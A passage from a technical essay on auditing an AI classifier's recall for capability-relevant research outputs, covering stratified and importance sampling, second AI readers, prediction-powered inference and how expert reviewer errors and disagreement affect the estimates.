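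If the laboratory changes the threshold because of what an audit found, it needs a fresh sample to test the new one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a way to test several thresholds without increasing the overall risk of error. The laboratory lists the thresholds and sets a limit on misses before anyone reads the sample. It starts with the threshold that flags the most outputs, then tests thresholds that flag progressively fewer, and stops at the first that fails. It can then use the last threshold that passed.

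For a small project, it may be simpler to read everything. Suppose it has nine confirmed findings and 800 unflagged outputs. A 90% recall floor allows one missed finding. To rule out two, experts would have to read about 620 of the unflagged outputs and find nothing, so they might as well read the other 180. Hedin similarly advises lawyers to skip a filter if checking it costs more than it saves.

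Shortening each reading to 15 minutes also cuts the time for the 2,600 readings from 1,300 hours to 650. But experts who hurry will overlook some misses, so the sample must grow. If they recognise three-quarters of the misses they read, they need about 3,400 readings, which take 860 hours. Halving the reading time saves time overall as long as the experts still recognise more than half of the misses, but the laboratory has to know what share they recognise to calculate the right sample size.

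If the laboratory lacks the budget for any of this, it can keep to its 400 readings and use them only to detect a serious failure. If the sample contains no misses, the laboratory can report that recall is probably above 55%, but that the audit was too small to tell whether recall is 60% or 95%.

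## Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

A laboratory with only 400 readings can use more of them on the unflagged outputs most likely to be misses. The classifier gave every output a score, and the unflagged outputs range from close to zero to just below the threshold. If the scores are informative, the outputs just below the threshold contain more than their share of the misses, so experts will find more misses by concentrating on those outputs than by sampling evenly.

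The simplest way to do this is stratified sampling. The laboratory divides the unflagged set into parts, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose the top stratum holds the 1,000 highest-scored unflagged outputs, including 35 of the 49 misses, and a second stratum holds the other 18,400 outputs, including the remaining 14 misses. The elusion rate is then 3.5% in the top stratum and 0.08% in the second.

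The experts read 300 outputs from the top stratum and find ten misses, then read 100 from the rest and find none. Treating this as one sample of 400 would give an elusion rate of 2.5%, or 485 misses, which is ten times too many. The correct estimate scales up each stratum separately and adds the results:

estimated misses = sum over strata of (stratum size × misses found / outputs read)

This gives 1,000 × 10/300 + 18,400 × 0/100 = 33 misses, and a recall of 84%. The formula is right on average, but each output read from the larger stratum now represents 184 outputs. About one time in 14, the 100 outputs read from that stratum will include a miss, which raises the estimate to about 220 misses and lowers the estimated recall to 45%.

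Strata can also be based on subject matter instead of scores. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines an AI label that marks job advertisements as remote or not. A check of the label's precision found nothing wrong, but in some groups of jobs, up to 26% of the advertisements labeled as not remote were remote. A laboratory could similarly stratify by research topic if it suspects that the classifier is weak on a particular topic, such as interpretability.

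### Dividing the readings

Three hundred readings in the top stratum turn out to be too many. For a fixed total, the estimate varies least when the number of readings in each stratum is proportional to

stratum size × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the stratum's own elusion rate. This comes to 184 for the top stratum and 507 for the rest, so the best split is about 106 readings to 294. A miss is 46 times as common in the top stratum, but the experts should read only about seven times as large a share of it.

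The laboratory doesn't know these rates, so it has to guess them or first read a small pilot sample from each stratum. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested the pilot method on CivilComments, a collection of 1.7 million news-site comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. About 100,000 were toxic. The researchers' crude filter, which removed comments containing any of ten keywords, caught only 33% of the toxic comments, although it classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly.

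Of the remaining comments, 4.1% were toxic. The researchers then hid the labels and counted how many they would have to reveal to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its value. They sorted the comments into strata using scores from a language model trained to recognise toxicity. The best designs needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling, while the worst needed no fewer. Wei and colleagues recommend making the strata equal in size and using a pilot sample to decide how to divide the remaining readings among them. When toxic comments were rarer, adding more strata didn't help, because the pilot found too few toxic comments in each stratum.

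The researchers also applied the method to December 2022 comments from six Reddit forums. They looked for personal attacks that moderators had left up, and labelled 50 comments from each of eight strata, or 400 per forum. Stratification cut the number of labels needed by between 15% and 42%. Estimated recall ranged from 10% on r/politics to 84% on r/legaladvice. These recall figures are upper limits, because the researchers had no text for the removed comments and assumed that every removal was a personal attack.

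The published intervals also look too narrow. For r/politics, Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value requires 1,033 labels, yet they report a margin of about 8% from only 400. Their planning formula gives a margin of around 30% for 400 labels, which would put recall between roughly 8% and 14% instead of the published 9.2% to 10.7%.

Personal attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of the visible comments, so they were at least six times as common as misses in the running example. With eight equal strata of 2,425 outputs, a pilot of 50 outputs per stratum would find about one miss in the top stratum, even if all 49 misses were there. That is too few to give a useful estimate of any stratum's rate, so the laboratory would have to rely on earlier audits.

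Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, worked out how to divide readings between flagged and unflagged items for classifiers that sort Yahoo Mail into categories such as travel and invoices. In one rare category, a random sample of 5,000 emails gave recall of 56% with a margin of 6.2 points. To get precision and recall each within 5 points, they calculated that 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged emails would be enough. Flagged emails would then be about 1.8 times as common in the sample as in the mail as a whole. In simulations, their 95% intervals contained the true recall 94% to 96% of the time, but those samples contained about ten or more misses on average.

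For the narrowest interval on recall, their formula sets the ratio of flagged to unflagged readings at

√(odds that an unflagged item is relevant / odds that a flagged item is relevant)

In the running example this is √(0.0025/0.43), or about 0.077. If the experts were reading 1,000 outputs only to estimate recall, they should read about 70 flagged outputs and 930 unflagged ones. They actually read 400 unflagged outputs and all 600 flagged ones, with good reason, since they need to find the 180 relevant ones among those flagged. But any extra hours for measurement should go to the unflagged set.

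### Giving each output its own chance

Importance sampling gives each output its own chance of selection instead of grouping outputs into strata. Each selected output is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, so an output with a 2% chance counts as 50 outputs. The estimated number of misses is the sum of the weights of the misses the experts find.

Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* describes how YouTube uses this method to estimate how many videos break its rules. Ideally, a video's chance of being selected is proportional to the square root of the probability that a video with its classifier score breaks the rules. An output with a 4% probability of being a miss should therefore be twice as likely to enter the sample as one with a 1% probability. Classifier scores are often not true probabilities, so YouTube estimates the probabilities from earlier reviews. This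 can go wrong if reviewers have never found a violation in some range of scores, because the estimated probability is then zero and the sampler never draws from that range again.

To prevent this, Liu mixes in some simple random sampling. If half of the 400 draws in the running example are simple random ones, no output can have a weight above 97, twice its weight in a simple random sample of 400. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) uses strata to protect against misleading scores, and samples with unequal chances within each stratum so that fewer labels are needed.

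Pinterest has run a system of this kind every day for more than a year. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report that weighting by risk score put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as weighting by views alone. In their simulation with 10,000 labels, making the selection chance proportional to the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by a further 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as using the plain score, because a few violations with low scores then carried very large weights. Such weights would be an even bigger problem with only 400 labels.

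The Wald interval hides this problem because it treats a range with no violations in the sample as certain to have none. Liu points out that importance sampling makes the problem worse by taking fewer items from that range.

### Adapting the sample as labels arrive

The selection chances depend on probabilities that the laboratory learns only by reading. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, therefore update them during the audit:

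1. Sort the items by classifier score into 256 groups, and use the scores as a first guess at the share of positives in each group.
2. Calculate the selection chances that would make the final estimate vary least if those guesses were right. Keep every chance that could affect the estimate above zero.
3. Draw a small batch, and record each item's weight under the chances in force when the computer drew it.
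4. Have people label the batch.
5. Update the guesses. A label also shifts the guesses for neighbouring groups, since items with similar scores probably have similar rates.
6. Return to step 2 until the labels run out, then calculate the estimate from all the weighted labels.

The weights from step 3 correct for the changing chances of selection, so the estimate approaches the true value as more outputs are labeled, even if the first guesses were poor. Smaller batches allow more frequent updates but make it harder for several experts to read at the same time.

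Marchant and Rubinstein compared the method with simple random sampling and three other designs on seven datasets, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. They estimated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. One dataset consisted of 53,753 pairs of product records, of which about one in a thousand described the same product. On this dataset, simple random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the methods that favoured informative items. Since this error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of labels, random sampling would have needed at least ten times as many labels to be as accurate. After 2,000 labels, the adaptive method was best or equal best on all but one dataset. Where positives were common, random sampling did about as well.

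Stratified sampling also did badly on the product records, but in this comparison it drew from each stratum in proportion to its size, so it didn't favour the promising strata. When the classifier's scores were already accurate, importance sampling with fixed selection probabilities did about as well as the adaptive method, so a laboratory with good scores gains little from using the adaptive method.

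Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, designed a similar method for budgets below 300 labels, closer to the budget in the running example. On image classifiers, it matched competing methods with as little as a tenth of the labels. Part of the saving comes from sampling only the highest-scored items and widening the range with each batch. In the running example, the first batch would come from the top 3,600 outputs, so the other 16,400 could not be selected. The researchers acknowledge that this may leave out some false negatives, but accept the resulting bias because the estimates vary much less. That tradeoff is sensible for comparing image classifiers, but less so for an audit meant to find false negatives.

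### What a clean sample still allows

A guarantee about recall has to hold even if the scores are misleading. Suppose the experts read 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring outputs and 100 of the other 18,400, and find no misses. For those 100 readings, the formula for simple random samples gives an upper limit of about 540 misses among the 18,400. If the experts had instead read 400 of the 18,400 and found no misses, the limit would be about 137, but they would have read none of the top 1,000.

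The limit for the whole unflagged set is also about 540, because a clean sample is most likely when all the misses are in the stratum that the experts read least. Recall could then be as low as 25%, compared with 55% after 400 clean readings from a simple random sample. In general, the limit after a clean stratified sample is about 3/f misses, where f is the share read in the least-read stratum. For a given number of readings, f is largest when the experts read the same share of every stratum, so favouring any stratum raises the limit.

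The table compares three ways to use 400 readings. The middle columns give the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses when the true number is 49:

| Readings in top 1,000 / rest | Top holds 45 misses | Top holds 35 | Top holds 3 | Misses a clean sample allows | Recall at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 48 | 48 | 48 | 145 | 55% |
| 100 / 300 | 25 | 34 | 53 | 183 | 50% |
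| 300 / 100 | 29 | 51 | 92 | 540 | 25% |

The 300/100 split gives a steadier estimate than simple random sampling only if at least 37 of the 49 misses are in the top stratum. The 100/300 split does better in both cases where the scores are informative, does only slightly worse if the scores are useless, and lowers the guaranteed recall by only five points. It seems a reasonable default for a laboratory that wants both an estimate and a guarantee.

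The guarantee matters most for confident errors, which are relevant outputs that the classifier scored close to zero. The interpretability report with a cheaper model design in its appendix could easily be one. If the classifier had missed 200 findings and scored all of them low, a simple random sample of 400 would have less than a 2% chance of containing none of them, compared with about a one-in-three chance for the 300/100 split. The 180 confirmed findings can't show how common such errors are, because they all scored above the threshold.

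### A second AI reader

A second AI model could read all 19,400 unflagged outputs, but the number it marks wouldn't be a reliable count of the misses. Suppose it marks 80% of misses and 0.5% of irrelevant outputs. It will then mark 136 outputs, made up of 39 of the 49 misses and 97 irrelevant outputs. Dobi and colleagues similarly warn that when one item in a thousand breaks the rules, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the apparent violations false.

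The laboratory can use the marks to form strata instead. The experts read all 136 marked outputs and confirm 39 misses. The 19,264 unmarked outputs contain the other ten misses, and the experts read a random sample of 264 of these outputs. The standard deviation of the estimate is 27, compared with 48 for simple random sampling, and the experts also recover 39 findings that would otherwise have gone unread. There is an 87% chance that the sample of 264 contains no misses. In that case, up to about 217 misses may remain, and the classifier and the second reader together have a recall of at least 50%.

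*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used an AI reader this way on about five million police reports of car crashes in Texas. A word search picked out 6,840 reports that might mention a pregnancy, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. The same model then read 499,306 of the remaining reports, and people who couldn't see its answers checked a stratified sample. The corrected estimate was 5,467 crashes, so the word search had missed very few. But police officers usually describe a pregnancy in plain words, and it will be much harder for an AI reader to judge whether an unfamiliar training method saves computing power.

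Prediction-powered inference uses the same AI labels differently. The experts read a simple random sample, and the difference between their labels and the AI's corrects the AI's total:

estimated misses = outputs the AI marked + 19,400 × average of (expert label − AI label)

Each label is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Suppose the experts find one miss in 400 outputs, and the AI labeled that output and two others as misses. The expert label minus the AI label then averages −2/400, so the estimate is 136 − 97 = 39. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for any sample size, however poor the AI labels are.

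An estimate that is right on average can still vary a lot. With this AI reader, the standard deviation is 71, compared with 48 when the AI is ignored, because false alarms outnumber real misses. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to multiply every AI label by the number λ (lambda) that minimises the variation. Here the best λ is about 0.29, which lowers the standard deviation to 42. If the AI wrongly marked only 0.05% of irrelevant outputs, the standard deviation would be about 30. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that uninformative predictions save no readings. When misses are this rare, reading every output the AI marked works better than prediction-powered inference, unless the AI marks too many to read.

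*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) combines the correction with adaptive sampling. The method is more likely to send an item to people when the AI labels leave its human label uncertain, but every item has some minimum chance of being sent. The intervals stay valid however often the auditor looks at the results, so the auditor can stop once the interval is narrow enough. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. That width suits a preference rate near 50%, but it is 40 times the elusion rate in the running example.

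### When both models miss the same findings

All of these savings shrink if the second reader overlooks what the classifier overlooked. Gao and colleagues note that different language models often make highly correlated errors. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* allows a rough check. Its researchers had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for four kinds of flaw in records of AI agents taking tests. People labelled a sample of marked and unmarked records, weighted by the inverse of their selection chances. The last column below gives the share that at least one model would have caught if their errors had been independent:

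| Flaw | GPT-5.4 caught | Sonnet 4.6 caught | At least one caught | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers within the agent's reach | 70% | 42% | 75% | 83% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% | 59% |
| Guessable tasks | 93% | 44% | 93% | 96% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% | 78% | 78% |

Only the first row suggests much overlap, and the uncertainty is large. For broken tools, the 95% interval for the share that at least one model caught runs from 45% to 100%. The human reviewers could also see the models' output, so they may have missed some of the flaws that the models missed. That would make the models' errors look more independent than they were.

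Shared errors distort an estimate most when it uses the agreement between two models to infer how many findings both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose the second reader also reads the flagged outputs, and recognises 150 of the 180 confirmed findings but only nine of the 49 misses, for 159 findings in total. If those 159 were the same share of all findings as 150 is of 180, there would be 159 × 180/150, or about 191, findings altogether. The classifier's recall would then appear to be 94%, although it is actually 79%. The method relies on the two readers' errors being independent, an assumption that Rafe and Das list among those that fail most often.

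Prediction-powered inference is still right on average in this case, but a single audit can be far off. Suppose the second reader raises no false alarms. There is about a 43% chance that a random sample of 400 contains none of the 40 findings that both models missed. The experts and the second reader then agree on every output in the sample, so the correction is zero, the estimate is nine misses, and the usual interval runs from nine to nine. The exact bound still allows up to 145 findings that both models missed, the same number as without a second reader.

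A second model may miss different findings than the classifier does if it comes from another company, or if it reads the logs when the classifier saw only the report. The laboratory can test this only by having people read outputs that neither model flagged, so it should reserve a fixed number of human readings for a random sample of those outputs, however good the second model appears to be.

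## When expert reviewers disagree or make mistakes

Nearly all the calculations so far assume that the experts label every output correctly. But experts make mistakes and disagree with one another, and when an audit finds only one or two misses, a single wrong label greatly changes the estimate.

Suppose two experts read the same unflagged output. One grades its finding as moderate, which makes the output a miss, and the other grades it as "none". The second expert may have carelessly skipped the appendix that contains the finding, or read it without knowing enough about chip design to see that the method saves computing power. Or both experts may understand the output equally well but disagree about whether the criterion covers it. A second reading will often reveal carelessness, and an expert from the right field can supply missing knowledge. But if the dispute is about the criterion, more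 reading won't settle it, because the output has no correct label until the laboratory clarifies its rule.

Oard and Webber describe how Grossman and Cormack tried to separate mistakes from disputes by re-reading documents from a 2009 evaluation of legal search, choosing cases where a senior lawyer had overruled the first reviewer on appeal. They thought the senior lawyer was clearly right in almost 90% of these cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, and that the remaining 5% or so were open to argument. Most of the disagreements were therefore mistakes, but the organisers had asked teams to appeal only against clear errors, which would have kept many real disputes out of the sample.

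Expertise mattered little in legal review. Law students were no more consistent than library science students, and in one comparison two high-school students were more reliable than the law students who had first labelled the documents. Expertise probably matters more in an audit of research, because far fewer people can follow training code than can understand a business email.

### Measuring agreement when misses are rare

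The obvious measure of agreement, the share of outputs to which two experts give the same label, can be high even when they agree on no misses. Suppose both read all 400 sampled outputs and each reports four misses, with no overlap. They still agree on 392 outputs, or 98%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

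A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each expert labels 1% of outputs as misses, so by chance they would agree on 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.02% of outputs. They actually agreed on 98%, so kappa is −0.01. If two of the four miss labels had been on the same output, raw agreement would have risen only to 99%, but kappa would have been 0.49.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to more complicated designs. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of experts, even if each reads a different selection of outputs, and it can give more weight to a disagreement between "none" and "major" than to one between "minor" and "moderate". In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), for example, 16 volunteers rated AI developers' reports in changing pairs, and alpha was 0.75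 for one set of reports and 0.83 for another.

Kappa can be very low when one label is rare, even if reviewers usually agree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms from reviews of published papers. Two scientists independently rated each of 908 criticisms. They agreed 88% of the time on whether a criticism had enough evidence behind it, yet kappa was only 0.12. The researchers preferred Gwet's AC1, which models chance agreement differently and came to 0.86.

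AC1 would be a poor choice for an audit, because it comes to 0.98 even in the example where the two experts share no misses. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) also cites a warning that AC1 can't simply replace kappa, because AC1 changes the underlying model. A laboratory that wants to know whether its experts recognise the same misses should report positive agreement, which is twice the number of misses both experts reported, divided by the sum of their totals. If each expert reports four misses, positive agreement is 0% when they share none and 50% when they share two.

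### How much experts disagree in practice

The best evidence on how consistently people judge AI research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014 and 2021 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the second. The 2021 committees didn't know that anyone had duplicated their papers. The last two columns below follow from the published counts:

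| Decision | Papers | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the paper, 2014 | 166 | 74% | 0.33 | 51% |
| Accept the paper, 2021 | 882 | 77% | 0.34 | 49% |
| Select it as a highlight, 2021 | 882 | 95% | 0.08 | 11% |
| Flag it for ethics review, 2021 | 882 | 96% | 0.11 | 13% |

Raw agreement is highest for the two rare decisions, even though the committees agreed least about which papers to pick for them. Flagging papers for ethics concerns is the most like an audit, since reviewers were looking for something rare and loosely defined. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

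Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked senior reviewers about the papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of the answers, the reviewers said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some splits arose because one committee had spotted a wrong proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for how strict each reviewer was, about half of the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share.

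Studies of search evaluation report similar levels of agreement. Across those that Oard and Webber collect, kappa averages about 0.4 and positive agreement about 50%, with more variation between topics than between pairs of reviewers. In one study, assessors who judged the same document twice changed their minds about 15% of the time. Agreement also tended to be higher in samples containing many relevant documents than in whole collections, so a laboratory that measures agreement only on flagged outputs will probably overestimate agreement on the unflagged ones.

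*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a study of dual-use computer security, comes closer to measuring capability relevance. Three security experts rated requests to demonstrate a software flaw on a four-point scale of how much work an attacker would still have to do after getting a correct answer. Pairs of experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether a request was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.615. These experts had detailed instructions and a single, fairly concrete question, so a laboratory shouldn't expect much better agreement from its first attempt at grading research outputs.

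No study seems to have had AI researchers independently judge the same outputs for capability relevance. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), three annotators decided from titles and abstracts whether papers were about alignment. After a first round of 100 papers, their kappa on that question rose by 0.25, which suggests that a practice round is worth the time. But 497 of the 790 papers they reviewed were about alignment, so they weren't looking for anything rare.

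Even researchers describing their own work can find it hard to judge how relevant it is to capabilities. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on training AI systems from human feedback, includes a completed questionnaire about its effects on capabilities. According to the answers, the work doesn't directly advance capabilities on any applied task, but better reward modelling may lead to further capability gains in advanced systems. From those answers, one expert could reasonably rate the paper's capability relevance as "none" and another as "moderate".

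### When experts report false misses

A reviewer's specificity is the chance that he correctly labels an irrelevant output. Even with a specificity of 99%, a reviewer who checked 400 irrelevant outputs would wrongly count four of them as misses on average. Each sampled output represents 48.5 unflagged outputs, so the laboratory would estimate 194 misses in an unflagged set that contained none, and put recall at 48% instead of 100%.

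The standard correction is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. Let p be the true elusion rate. Experts report a miss either because they recognise a real one or because they mislabel an irrelevant output, so

reported rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

where sensitivity is the chance that an expert recognises a real miss. Solving for p gives

p = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

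Suppose the experts report five misses in 400 outputs, a rate of 1.25%, with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The corrected rate is 0.0025/0.79 = 0.32%, or about 61 misses. But the estimate rises to 183 if specificity is really 99.5%, and falls to −62 if it is 98.5%. To measure specificity to within half a percentage point, the experts would have to read about 1,500 outputs already known to be irrelevant. Even if the laboratory knew sensitivity and specificity exactly, the estimate of 61 would have a standard error of about 136.

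*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with the same weakness. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which was measured in only 32 people without HIV. The correction also assumes that error rates measured in one group of people apply to the survey participants.

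An early survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had the same problem with a much better test. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports the researchers' revised estimate that 1.2% of people had antibodies, before weighting for demographics. The test's specificity could plausibly have been between 98.8% and 99.8%, so false positives alone could have produced positive results in 0.2% to 1.2% of the people tested. One reanalysis put the true rate of antibodies between 0% and 2.1%.

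The formula also becomes unstable when reviewers are barely better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that its denominator is then close to zero, which can make the interval very wide. Specificity may also differ between strata. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, which covers human review of industrial machine alarms, assumes that reviewers wrongly confirm 5% to 10% of false alarms in easy groups and 15% to 30% in a group with many hard cases. It corrects each group separately and replaces negative estimates with zero, but a zero produced this way doesn't show that a stratum has no missed findings.

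If the experts report no misses, the formula can't give a usable estimate. With 99% specificity and 80% sensitivity, it gives −246 misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tests AI judges of customer-service agents, describes a batch in which a judge reported no failures, and concludes that no reweighting of an absent signal can recover the true rate. After an audit with no reported misses, the experts' specificity is probably higher than 99%, because at 99% they would have only a 2% chance of reporting no false misses among 400 irrelevant outputs.

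In a small audit, checking the reported misses takes less time than correcting the estimate for errors among them. A second expert who spends three hours on each of five reported misses needs 15 hours, while reading 1,500 known irrelevant outputs takes 750. But these checks can only raise the estimated recall, because they can remove reported misses but can't find those the first expert overlooked.

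### When experts overlook real misses

Overlooked misses are harder to deal with because they look exactly like irrelevant outputs. They affect recall less than one might expect, however, if the experts are equally likely to overlook findings in both sets. Let s₁ be the experts' sensitivity on flagged outputs and s₂ their sensitivity on unflagged ones. The 180 confirmed findings then imply 180/s₁ relevant outputs in the flagged set. If M is the number of misses an audit with perfect experts would allow, the real number could be as high as M/s₂. Recall is therefore at least

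(180/s₁) / (180/s₁ + M/s₂) = 180 / (180 + M × s₁/s₂)

Only the ratio of the two sensitivities matters. After 400 readings without a miss, M is 145, and the bounds are:

| Sensitivity on flagged outputs | Sensitivity on unflagged outputs | Recall at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 55% |
| 60% | 60% | 55% |
| 90% | 70% | 49% |
| 90% | 60% | 45% |
| 90% | 40% | 36% |

In the fourth row, the flagged set really contains 200 relevant outputs, and the unflagged set could contain about 241.

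This is the recall of the classifier alone. If experts recognise only 180 of the 200 relevant outputs that the classifier flagged, the whole process could have caught as few as 180 of 441 findings, or 41%. ACEDS reports a 2026 study of a legal review in which the software reported 100% recall because a sample of the documents it had discarded contained no relevant ones. A specialist then read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the process had treated each document, and estimated recall at 64%. Reviewers had wrongly rejected relevant documents that the software had shown them.

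Reviewers' sensitivity is probably lower on unflagged outputs, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In the running example, 30% of flagged outputs are relevant, compared with 0.25% of unflagged ones.

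Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The hospital's experts missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than six radiologists who later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases were positive. The usual explanation, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find a target give up sooner and inspect less of the image before they answer "absent".

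An expert who has read 200 dull reports in a row could easily start skimming appendices too, especially if told that the classifier has already judged the reports irrelevant. Nobody knows whether the effect is as large for a half-hour reading as for a quick look at an image. If it were, sensitivities of 90% and 70% would be a reasonable guess, and a clean audit would support a recall of at least 49%. Boredom might also have the opposite effect. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* examines whether people widen a category when clear examples become rare, which in an audit would lead reviewers to count irrelevant reports as findings the classifier missed.

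### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to remove each output's score, flag status and any mention of the team responsible before the experts see it. The team's name matters because, as Ren and colleagues complain, people often treat work as safety-relevant simply because it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, also hid each model's identity, any reference label and the other expert's judgment. The two experts could mark a case as ambiguous, and a third settled the uncertain ones. Before the third expert's review, the 95% interval for the kappa between the first two was 0.69 to 0.85. Hiding an output's origin takes little more than some programming, but research logs contain many clues to it, and removing too much could remove the finding itself.

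Blinding works poorly if the experts know that everything in the pile is unflagged. The laboratory can therefore mix in flagged outputs, say 100 confirmed findings and 50 that experts rejected. About 18% of the pile is then relevant, and the extra reading takes 75 hours. The experts must not have read those outputs before. This also measures the experts' sensitivity. If they recognise 60 of the 100 planted findings, their sensitivity is probably between 50% and 70%. Their sensitivity to real misses may be lower, because the classifier caught all the planted findings, which may be easier to recognise. If the laboratory has misses from earlier audits, it would be better to plant those.

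Having a second expert read all 400 outputs takes another 200 hours. If each expert recognises 60% of misses and their errors are independent, together they recognise 84%. With 90% sensitivity on flagged outputs, the recall bound after a clean audit rises from 45% to 54%. But if the second expert spends those 200 hours on 400 new outputs and finds nothing, the bound rises to 62%. Reading new outputs is therefore a better use of time, provided that the laboratory has a decent estimate of sensitivity. Double reading makes more sense for the mixed pile's planted outputs, where there are enough relevant ones to show whether experts disagree.

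Adjudication, in which a third expert settles disagreements, takes little time when few outputs are in dispute. At three hours each, ten disputed outputs take 30 hours. But adjudicators make mistakes too, and their decisions can depend on what they are told. Oard and Webber compare two years of a legal search evaluation. In 2009, when the teams explained their appeals, the senior lawyer upheld 78% of them. In 2010, the lawyer saw no explanations and couldn't tell which documents were under appeal, and the figure fell to 38%. The explanations may have helped the lawyer notice passages, or they may have changed the lawyer's idea of relevance. An adjudicator in an audit should probably see the reasons for both labels but not the reviewers' names.

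### Combining several experts' labels

When three experts read the same outputs, the laboratory needs a rule for turning their labels into one answer. The table assumes that each expert has 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity and makes errors independently:

| Rule | Sensitivity | False misses in 400 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert decides | 60% | 4 | 200 |
| At least two of three report a miss | 65% | 0.1 | 600 |
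| Any of the three reports a miss | 94% | 12 | 600 |

A majority vote removes almost all the false misses but hardly improves sensitivity. Saebo and colleagues used one for their security ratings, and it suited their data because risky requests weren't rare. In an audit, it could easily discard a real miss that only one expert knew enough to recognise. If three experts are available, it is better to count an output as a possible miss when any of them reports it, then adjudicate. Checking 12 or 13 outputs adds about 40 hours.

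Latent-class models try to learn which experts to trust. The best known, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, treats the true label as unknown and works in a loop:

1. Guess each output's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Use those guesses to estimate each expert's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of outputs that are relevant.
3. Recalculate the probability that each output is relevant, giving more weight to experts who seem reliable.
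4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers the medical version of this problem, where no test is fully reliable. The method needs enough data to estimate all its unknowns. Two experts produce three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns (the elusion rate and two error rates for each expert). Three experts produce seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough in theory. In practice, 400 unflagged outputs with one miss among them provide almost no information about any expert's sensitivity. The 600 flagged outputs would give better estimates, but the experts' sensitivities may differ on the unflagged set.

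The basic model also assumes that experts' errors are independent given the true label. If all three experts overlook the same findings, the model will assign those outputs a high probability of being irrelevant. If two experts read the criterion narrowly and one reads it broadly, the model will rate the third as unreliable, even though nobody has made a mistake.

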